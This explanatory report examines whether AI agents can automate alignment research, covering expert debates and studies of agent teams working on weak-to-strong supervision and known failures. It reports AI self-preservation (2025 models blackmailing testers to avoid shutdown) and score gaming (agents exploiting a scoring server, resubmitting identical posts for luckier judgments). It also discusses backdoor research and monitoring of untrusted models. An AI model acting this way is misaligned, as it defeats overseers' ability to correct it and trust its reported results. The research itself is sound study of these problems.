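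The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Soares's evidence that new concepts take years comes from human careers, but an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in six months. A new model also learns about a field's failed approaches during training, though it learns the field's wrong concepts from the same texts.

The 2026 proofs also weaken the premise, at least for problems that people have already stated. They are much weaker evidence about how long it takes to find concepts for a problem that nobody can state. Thinking faster also won't help a mid-capability AI that can't take the next step at all.

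### Researchers who don't "stack"

Soares also claims that the best alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with their own vision goes in a new direction. The research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's founders, don't help each other, and he sees the same among several later arrivals. Assistants and collaborators might make one such person twice as fast. Soares has tried and failed several times to get people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction.

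He thinks this is because the space of possible approaches is enormous and most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. Two people with such intuitions are unlikely to have the same one. He considers this healthy for a young field, but it worries him because if every path took exactly 30 years to reach a solution, starting more paths wouldn't produce one any sooner.

He calls this a crude model and accepts that real paths differ in length. Critics think the differences matter a lot, because the field needs only one path to succeed. If each path takes 30 years on average but has the same chance of succeeding every year, ten independent paths would produce a first success after three years on average, the same as if the ten researchers' work had added up perfectly. A more cautious assumption is that every path needs at least ten years, plus a further 20 on average.

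| Number of paths | Exactly 30 years each | 30 years on average, no minimum | 30 years on average, at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 4 months | 10.2 years |

The last column seems the most realistic. Going from one path to ten saves 18 years, and going from ten to 100 saves less than two.

Many paths probably lead nowhere. In the discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Nathan Helm-Burger suggests setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and assuming that perhaps 1% will succeed. With 1,000 teams, about ten would be on a workable path, and on the cautious assumption the first of those would finish after about 12 years. The work of the other 990 would still be of some use, because people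 who enter the field later could read about their dead ends and avoid them.

These calculations hold only if the paths differ, and Soares complains that human researchers' paths do. Copies of one AI model share their intuitions, so their work may stack well, but they would mostly be working on the same path.

### Why experiments might not be enough

Companies have made AI much more powerful without learning much about how it works. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares expects this to remain the fastest way to build more powerful systems, so companies may gain experience without gaining understanding. He thinks humanity is unlikely to succeed in aligning AI smarter than itself without some "science of artificial minds". Such a science would also probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. The chapter on companies' alignment efforts in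 Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science".

Experiments usually correct a field's mistakes eventually. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction. If researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, the developer may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

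*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company training an AI to make money can start with a simulated trading account, move to a real one and then let the AI run a business. Each step is riskier and more informative than the last, but the company can survive some failures. The direct test of alignment would be to give a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over. That is too dangerous, so researchers have to use safer substitutes and find some reason to believe that the results carry over. A reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly commented that developers can ultimately judge capabilities work by revenue, but can judge alignment only by fallible human opinion.

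The strongest case that alignment research is missing a theory is that thousands of experiments on weak systems are compatible with many different predictions about strong ones, and more experiments of the same kind won't show which prediction is right. A theory could show this by explaining why a system behaves as it does. Some people add that a superintelligence is like a rocket, where the forces are so extreme that engineers must understand every part well.

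Carlsmith agrees that building a safe superintelligence will need deep understanding, but he doesn't think this rules out getting that understanding from experiments. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, and physicists could still test its predictions. He asks how much untestable research went into learning to build rockets and nuclear reactors. He also points out that people often make sound predictions about situations they have never tested. For example, he can be confident that his friend Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one.

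The example of Bob is less reassuring than it sounds, because we know a lot about how people behave with knives and nothing about how a superintelligence behaves with a chance to take over. But Carlsmith's broader point is good. If a theory of minds makes no testable predictions, it is hard to see how it would help people build a safe mind.

### Carlsmith's two-stage plan

Carlsmith expects that the full route to safe superintelligence will include conceptual work that nobody can test when it is needed. He is cautiously optimistic that people won't need much more of it before they can build AI that does the rest. Similarly, someone might build an AI that can do physics without first making much progress in physics.

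He would therefore start by automating research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. Researchers can run alignment experiments at the speed of computers, look directly inside the models, and often use less computing power than capabilities research needs. They would then use a huge amount of this automated labour to find out when to trust AI on conceptual questions.

One of Carlsmith's examples of what the automated researchers could do is an experiment in which some string theory results are missing from an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory could try to reach those results by questioning the AI or by listening to two copies of it debate. If either method works reliably, that is evidence that it can help people supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

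Philosophy has no list of correct answers, so researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people catch them. For forecasting, they could test AIs on events after their training data ends. They could also train an AI on easy problems and see whether it still tries to answer honestly on harder ones that people can only just grade. If it does, that is some reason to trust it on problems that nobody can grade.

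The plan would turn part of a serial problem into a parallel one, since thousands of agents could test supervision methods at once. Its last step is the weakest, because a deliberately planted mistake may be much easier to find than one the whole field makes, and deciding how far the experiments apply is itself a conceptual question.

One critic objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual progress, and gave an example from biology. Nerve cells release chemicals into the gap between cells and later reabsorb them. Some sources put the time this reabsorption takes at about 1 millisecond, and others at about 10. The critic believes the lower figure comes from measuring how quickly the chemical leaves the gap and assuming that reabsorption removes it, when most of it drifts away. Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and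 conclude that biology is messy. It takes conceptual thinking to notice that an experiment doesn't measure what the experimenters think it does.

Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking that produces it. Once an AI suggests that the chemical drifts away, biologists can test the suggestion. He agreed that ordinary science needs conceptual thinking and sees this as good news, because companies that want AI to do biology will have to make it good at conceptual thinking.

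The critic answered that people can usually check an idea an AI says is missing, but not its assurance that nothing is missing. Carlsmith said that this is equally true of AI development, where companies also want to hear every good idea, so the problem doesn't make alignment especially hard to automate. His argument works better for discoveries than for safety. A company that overlooks a better design makes slower progress, while one that overlooks a gap in its safety argument may not get another try. Carlsmith himself lists these higher stakes as one reason comparisons with other sciences are only partly comforting.

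### Leike's case for optimism

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike is more hopeful than Carlsmith about how much of the work people can already measure. He starts with 2025. Some theories predicted that heavy reinforcement learning would make models pursue their own aims and hide them. In early results, some models lied often, and most would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. This worried Leike enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic.

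Later models behaved much better. Anthropic measures this with automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September was a lot more aligned than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced behaviour such as blackmail to almost zero. Leike acknowledges that the measure is very imperfect, but static tests and users' impressions also suggested that the models had improved.

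His second reason is that, as in his 2022 plan, people only need to align an AI researcher that is as good as they are and that they trust more than themselves. They will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. He argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too.

He thinks that such a researcher can make progress without solving the problem of judging vague, open-ended work. Weak-to-strong supervision already has a score, automated auditing provides one for the models that companies release, and automated attacks can test the safeguards around untrusted models. In other areas, people could write marking criteria and refine them until they are hard to cheat.

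Leike would still make up for an AI's poor taste with many attempts, and would have it replicate the most interesting results. He says decisions requiring taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. If that fraction were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, the team could work 20 times as fast. AI was useful well before it could do that. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

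Leike acknowledges that his team spent much of 2025 trying to improve AI supervision of hard, vague tasks and made little progress. He also acknowledges that today's models are the easy case, because people can still understand what they do. A critic added that even routine work involves too many small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, for anyone to check them all. Leike replied that most of those judgements don't matter much and that people will keep reviewing the important results.

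The 20-fold speed-up is possible only if the 5% consists of ordinary decisions. If it includes a concept that takes 25 years to find, the team will reach that obstacle sooner and then wait. So Leike and Soares can agree about everything Anthropic measured in 2025 and still disagree about whether such a concept is missing. Better scores on present models are good evidence that simple methods work on those models, but much weaker evidence that they will work on systems whose work people can't follow.

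### Parallel work can be hard to check

Soares sorts research by whether many people can do it at once, while Carlsmith sorts it by whether people can check the results. These two properties are easy to confuse because observing present systems is easy to divide among many people and easy to check, while developing theories of minds is hard to divide and hard to check.

| Task | Can many work on it at once? | Can people check the result? |
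|---|---|---|
| Running an existing evaluation on a new model | Yes, almost without limit | Yes, by running it again |
| Improving training to fix a known failure | Mostly, though good changes build on earlier ones | Yes, where benchmarks exist |
| Interpreting a circuit | Yes, with different teams on different circuits | Partly, by altering the circuit |
| Designing a test for a new failure | Yes, with rival designs | Only partly |
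| Defining what safe delegation requires | Only a little | Mostly by argument |

An evaluation is easy to divide because each test question is separate, but deciding what to evaluate takes more judgement. Bowkis and colleagues note that an AI searching for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to set up and how to interpret the model's actions.

Researchers have found that improving a training method is the easiest task to turn into a contest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents working on ten known failures. According to Anthropic, public benchmarks already exist for many of these, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for prompts that get round a model's safeguards. But a good score can't rule out every side effect. The study tested for damage to other abilities only in mathematics,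 college-level knowledge and following instructions, and it didn't test whether the improvements survive much further training.

A circuit is a group of connected parts inside a model that together carry out an operation. In one case that Carlsmith cites, researchers found a model working backwards to select a false answer, while its written reasoning suggested otherwise. They tested their explanation by changing the relevant parts and checking whether the model's behaviour changed as expected. Such a test can show that a part matters, but the explanation may still be incomplete.

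Tests for new failures can be designed in parallel, but they are hard to check. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the job as turning alignment's conceptual challenges into concrete, measurable tasks. A thousand agents could propose a thousand tests in a day. Researchers could then deliberately train a model to have the failure and see which tests detect it. But a failure that arises on its own may look different from the one they created, so somebody still has to judge whether each test measures the right thing. Adding agents would mainly increase the number of tests waiting for that person's review.

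A mathematical proof can have the opposite combination. Suppose someone wants to prove that honest AIs will win a certain kind of debate. The proof may need a long chain of steps, each apparent only after the one before, but a computer can check the finished proof in minutes. More copies of a middling AI may not help much, while a faster or more capable AI could help a lot. People could rely on the result without following how the AI found it, but they would still have to judge whether the theorem describes real debates.

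Experimental work can be serial too. Africa reports that Google DeepMind's work on training AIs through debate has gone slowly, despite very strong teams with access to automation. Many of the problems, such as AI jurors whose judgements were too similar, were hard to anticipate. A team may discover such a problem only after it has solved earlier ones and has a working system to test.

Safe delegation combines both difficulties. Before people let one model do the research that aligns its successor, they need to decide what counts as success and what evidence would be enough. In Africa's version of the task, they must define what it means for one model to "align" the next, precisely enough to write the procedure as an outline of a computer program. An AI could offer 20 candidate definitions at once, but the flaws in one definition often show what the next should include, and no experiment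 can establish that a definition captures the original worry. Africa expected AI help to make this work only perhaps twice as productive, because a person would still have to recognise the right definition.

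## What have teams of AI researchers achieved on alignment problems?

Teams of AI agents have beaten human baselines, at low cost, on several alignment problems where a program or another model could score each attempt. Researchers call such problems *outcome-gradable*. The agents make progress by *hill-climbing*, which means trying changes and keeping those that raise the score. There is much less evidence on alignment problems without a good score, and the results are mixed.

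Most of the evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. Anthropic calls the AI agents in these experiments *automated alignment researchers*. They propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results without a person directing each step.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

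The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

**PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)**

The best accuracy is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. As an invented example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

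In the study's main comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing power for training.

Each agent had its own isolated workspace and decided what to try. The agents could read one another's findings on a forum and copy one another's code. They could also send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they could pick whichever method happened to do best on the test data. The figure of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

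### Was it persistence or ability?

This comparison doesn't separate persistence from insight. The two researchers put in 112 hours in total if they worked eight hours a day for seven days, or 168 if they worked twelve, so the agents' 800 hours were about five to seven times as many. The agents could also invent new methods, while the humans only tuned existing ones. The result would be easier to interpret if people had also had 800 hours to invent methods, or if the agents had been limited to the four methods the humans tuned.

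One of the agents' simpler methods suggests that much of their success came from persistence. The student trains first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. This method reached 0.68, about three times the human result. One of the methods the humans tuned already trained the student on the teacher's confident answers, so the agents' version is a fairly small variation on it. People with enough time can find variations like this by trying many of them.

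The agents were not much cheaper than the people in this case. Anthropic paid alignment researchers $150 an hour for its August study. At that rate, 112 hours of human work would cost $16,800 before computing costs, nearly as much as the whole team of agents cost. But a company can easily buy another 800 hours of agent work, while experienced alignment researchers are scarce.

### How the agents' ideas narrowed

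Each of the nine agents began with a different suggestion, such as using tools for looking inside models or changing how much weight each training example received. When Wen and colleagues ran another team of nine without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Anthropic reports that this team still scored almost three times the human baseline, which puts its score just under 0.69.

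To measure the narrowing, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and calculated the *Shannon entropy*:

**entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)**

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of ideas in each family. The entropy is 0 bits if every agent is working on the same family, 2 bits if they are spread evenly over four families, and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. Entropy fell quickly in the team without suggestions and fell much less in the team with them.

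Vague suggestions seem to work better than specific ones. In earlier trials, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to choose from, and they made much less progress. The pool was heavily skewed towards self-training, and many of the ideas that sounded sensible failed. Telling the agents to follow a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their progress. Without one, they would often run a small experiment to test the assumption behind an idea before committing to full training. Wen and colleagues didn't check these lessons at full scale.

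The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, keeps only the examples where the teacher's answer fits the way the student already groups similar examples. Someone relying on the researchers' taste might never have tried some of these directions. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste, and Wen and colleagues ask whether research needs taste at all or "just diversity". But people supplied much of the diversity in this experiment by choosing the nine starting points.

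### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A method may work on one dataset only because of something peculiar to that dataset. To check for this, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and programming, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
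| The agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The agents' second best | 0.75 | Worse than the teacher alone |

The score of 0.47 is still about double the human baseline. The other method failed at programming because it relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate there than in mathematics.

Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within random noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's answers is to be right, partly from the student's own preferences, and uses those estimates to correct the training data, but Sonnet 4's preferences between replies were too weak to correct much.

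Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured these preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model to choose. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the agents' work can't help large models, but there is also no evidence yet that this experiment produced anything useful at production scale.

### Ten failures at once

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved on to ten known failures of language models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

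Four other agents first wrote a survey of the published research. Each researcher agent then repeated a cycle. It read the survey and its colleagues' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. Once a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. Each team could continue for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

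Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark is the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 64%, 64% and 8% of the gaps scores 32%, although the ordinary average is 45%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so agents can't succeed by fixing only the easy part of a failure.

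| Failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No human ideas |
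| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 7.4 |

The top method for every failure beat the untrained model both on the benchmarks the agents could see and on one they didn't know about. Methods that Chen and colleagues retested on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large kept their gains. They also did better in nearly all of the automated audits.

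These gains depended on using several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another, and it worsened results on a third benchmark. For jailbreaks, three larger teams trained and scored 453 methods in total, each team against its own single benchmark, and the winning methods' gains barely carried over to other benchmarks. If people had chosen only one benchmark, the agents would not have discovered this problem however long they persisted.

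The methods also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but their tests were so small that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it.

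### The agents against 28 researchers

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

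The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9). The difference was sometimes large, as with jailbreaks, where the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the best agent method closed 67%. The humans scored highest on deception, where their best idea closed more than half of the gap.

However, the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents could see a failure and try again, about 150 times per problem. An idea with one fixable flaw could score zero if it failed to improve one benchmark or damaged the model's other abilities. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison of ability.

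Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the agents did. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. An error of that size couldn't explain the difference on jailbreaks, but it could explain much of the difference on sycophancy, where the agents closed 26% of the gap and the best human idea closed 12%.

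The total hours per failure were surprisingly similar for agents and researchers. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours, or about 32 agent-hours. The researchers had up to 240 hours for 30 ideas, or up to about 34 hours per failure. At the study's rates of roughly $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, each failure cost about $130 with agents, not counting chips, and up to $5,100 with researchers. But the agents spent much of their time on experiments, which the researchers couldn't run.

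The time the agents took to overtake the humans gives some idea of how well they would have done without persistence. On reward hacking, they beat all five human ideas almost immediately. On jailbreaks, their early ideas were worse than the best of seven human ideas, which they took 14.5 hours to beat. A cleaner test of ability would compare each person's untested idea with an agent's first untested idea.

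### Why human ideas didn't help the agents

Chen and colleagues also ran 30 new teams that each started from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 teams that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these.

A likely reason is that the human ideas added little to what the agents already had. Both groups of teams read a survey of the field, which contains many human ideas. AI judges also rated the human ideas as no more novel than the agents' winning methods. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were essentially the same. Both train a model to answer a question under pressure as it would if asked plainly. This resembles the independent discoveries that Merton studied, except that the two discoverers had read much of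 the same literature.

Most of the agents' methods followed that literature closely. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that dates from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, mostly with a standard technique. For two failures, the agents switched to a different technique halfway through when it began to score higher, but this was a choice between well-known techniques rather than an insight.

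To see if the agents could be more original, Chen and colleagues ran two more searches in which a judge rejected any proposal it didn't find surprising enough. The winning methods were much more novel than the earlier winners and scored as well or better on the benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking was far safer than the original, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse. The agents could therefore find less obvious methods when required to, but they rarely did otherwise.

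### What more attempts added

Teams made most of their progress early, reaching on average about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. The later gains in score may also be less valuable than they appear. In audits of deception, where 10 is the worst score, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the team's ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The top-ranked methods therefore did little or no better in the audits than those near the middle, though Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure.

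Longer runs on larger models also slowed down. Twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, the best accepted score was 17.1 after a day and 21.6 at the end of the week. On the larger one, it reached 38.7 by the third day, and the agents then worked for another 80 hours and submitted 112 more versions without improving it. Chen and colleagues rejected some higher-scoring versions of both models, mostly because those versions refused too many harmless requests.

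A small experiment on sycophancy shows that many attempts can fail to make up for a missing idea. Chen and colleagues limited one team to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The team could use almost any data and proposed more methods than any other team, but its best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. A team that could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself closed 18.7%, and the team with no restrictions closed 26.4%.

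In this case, one extra technique helped more than any number of additional attempts with the old one. The agents already knew the technique, but the experimenters had forbidden it. If nobody had invented it yet, a team might have kept searching in the wrong place. Each condition had only one team, so the exact numbers could easily change in another run.

### A model that trains a stronger one

In most of the August study, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Companies that want to automate alignment would eventually need a trusted model that can align its more capable successor. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and this version of Opus scores 158, so Opus was only slightly stronger.

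The early version had received some initial alignment training but lacked most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of the gap.

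This is the most encouraging result in the study for people who hope to use each model to align the next, but it is easy to overstate. Sonnet 5 chose its solution by its score in this audit, while production training must handle many other kinds of behaviour. The two models were also close in ability. People had already decided which failures to look for, so the result doesn't show that a model can find failures in its successor that nobody has thought to measure.

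### Do agents need different directions?

The two Anthropic studies disagree about whether starting suggestions help. In April, different starting suggestions raised the final score from just under 0.69 to 0.97. In August, Chen and colleagues tested the question on jailbreaks, running three kinds of five-agent team seven times each. The agents either had no human idea, shared one, or each had a different one. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the noise.

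Giving each agent a different idea made the search more varied at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. Entropy started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared an idea. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits, which is what you would get if 92% of the methods came from one family and 8% from another.

Luck may explain part of the disagreement, because the April comparison used one team of nine for each condition, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same team can differ a lot. The kind of help also differed. April's agents received a vague area to explore, while August's received a complete method and instructions to implement it faithfully before trying anything else. August's instructions were closer to the specific ideas that had hurt progress in Wen and colleagues' early trials.

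The difference between the problems probably matters most. In August, the published literature already contained techniques that worked well, so agents that all followed it did well. In April, most of the published methods the researchers tried had scored only about 0.2, so agents that followed familiar approaches had more to gain from being pushed away from them.

Work outside Anthropic supports the idea that the value of variety depends on the problem. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent repeatedly on 13 long tasks in programming, optimisation and science. On one task, eight runs got stuck at scores from 68 to 100, and more computing power didn't close the gaps. Each run tended to keep refining the kind of solution it had chosen early.

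Cai and colleagues then tried interrupting the agent from time to time. Four copies continued from the same files but with an empty conversation history, and after a while the best one carried on alone. This method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs at the same total cost. The benefit varied by task. On one task, the new method doubled the average score of a single run, while on another all three approaches scored within 0.3% of each other.

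Clearing the history helped even with only one copy. August's agents already began each attempt with a fresh history and only a file of notes, which may be another reason different starting ideas added so little.

Agents can also do very well after converging. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a language model that had learned only to predict text and asked them to turn it into a useful assistant. This is general training rather than alignment research, but the setup is similar. In 104 hours and for about $12,000, the agents raised the model's score on hidden tests from 9.2 to 48.2, compared with 47.9 for the developer's own version.

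All four agents chose the same public dataset within the first hour, and the alternatives they tried later did worse. The agents combined known methods and built on one another's models. After the first 21 hours, every new best model included training by several agents. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless see the small number of different ideas as the clearest limit on the team, though they can't know how good the untried ideas would have been.

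Convergence is more worrying if the score is a poor measure of what people want. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) points out that a research loop may narrow to a few kinds of change because they reliably raise the score, even when they don't improve the system.

### When people haven't chosen the right measure

In both Anthropic studies, people decided what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) left that to an agent, which they asked to create hard but valid tests of AI research skills. The agent, running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, revised each test over ten rounds, while AI judges checked that the tasks were correct and worthwhile. Lower model scores meant that a test was harder, and so more useful.

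With no human direction, the best test the agent produced was too easy, and Muse Spark itself scored 90 out of 100. A person then asked, in one sentence, for a test of whether a reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism of a paper, and Muse Spark scored 84 on the result. When a person wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material, its score fell to 44. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in developing the three tests, scored 98, 83 and 66 on them.

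This result can be reconciled with the August finding that human ideas don't help, because the people contributed different things. Here they specified what a good benchmark would contain, whereas in August they suggested ways to improve scores on existing benchmarks, which the agents could find by experiment. The result is tentative because the comparison without human help was a single run on a subject the agent chose. The detailed instructions also came with better sources, so we can't tell how much the instructions alone helped.

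Researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety group, have used a system called ARCH on a wider range of alignment tasks. In each run, four to six Claude agents share findings and compete on a leaderboard for about 16 hours, typically making a couple of hundred submissions. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three of these runs.

One team had to train a model to connect arbitrary concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, without making it less coherent. The team's score rose steadily, although the agents spent some of their time pursuing high scores that were due to luck. Another team had to give a model a backdoor that further training wouldn't remove. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and researchers install them to study whether safety training can remove hidden behaviour.

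The best run was on the backdoor task, because of a mistake. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they could not improve it further. They then designed harder tests of their own, used these to improve their methods, and eventually found a way to make backdoors survive random further training. A second team with one fewer agent did much the same.

This is a small piece of evidence that agents can sometimes decide what to measure. They did so within a task that people had clearly defined, and their new tests were harder versions of the original test. Deciding what safe delegation requires would be a much bigger step.

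The third task was the most open-ended. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents mostly resubmitted the same text, hoping for a luckier score. The researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed the scoring and gave them a draft that a person was writing separately, but the agents soon went back to resubmitting.

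Arcadia's researchers repeated this run with a different Claude model. Both teams failed in the same way, and both chose the same main piece of evidence without anyone suggesting it: the share of a popular testing tool's code that Claude had written. After a restart cleared its history, one agent stopped chasing scores and began collecting new data from an online forum for alignment research. It went back to chasing scores when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

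## What happens when good and bad research results are hard to tell apart?

Some agents kept resubmitting the same blog post because the judges gave slightly different scores to identical text. Any search that keeps the highest-scoring result also rewards luck, even if nobody is trying to exploit the scoring. A company's gain from thousands of extra attempts therefore depends on how well it can judge them.

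### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a judge scores N research results, and each score is the result's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations σq and σe. If people keep the result with the highest score, its true quality will on average be:

**M × σq² ÷ √(σq² + σe²)**

M is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.5 for ten draws and 3.2 for 1,000. Scores have a standard deviation of √(σq² + σe²), so the winning score averages M times that. Quality accounts for only σq² ÷ (σq² + σe²) of the variance in scores, so on average only that fraction of the winning score reflects quality.

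If σq is 1 and σe is 2, the fraction is a fifth:

| Results judged | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

Searching through 1,000 results instead of ten raises the winner's score by 3.8 but its true quality by less than 0.8. People who trust the scores will think the extra searching helped five times as much as it did.

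Weak judging is especially a problem for a company that relies on mid-capability AI researchers. Suppose an expert's typical result is two standard deviations better than the AI's average one. With a perfect judge, the company could match the expert by picking the best of about 27 AI results, but with the noisy judge it would need about 150,000 to pick from.

Judging results better can take less work than producing more of them. If four reviewers with independent errors score each result, averaging their scores halves the error. The highest-scoring of ten results then has a true quality of about 1.1, the same as the highest-scoring of 100 results with one reviewer each.

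These numbers depend on the bell curves. If a few results are far better than all the others, they may stand out despite the noise. If the judge occasionally makes enormous errors, a long search will mostly find results that the judge has badly overrated.

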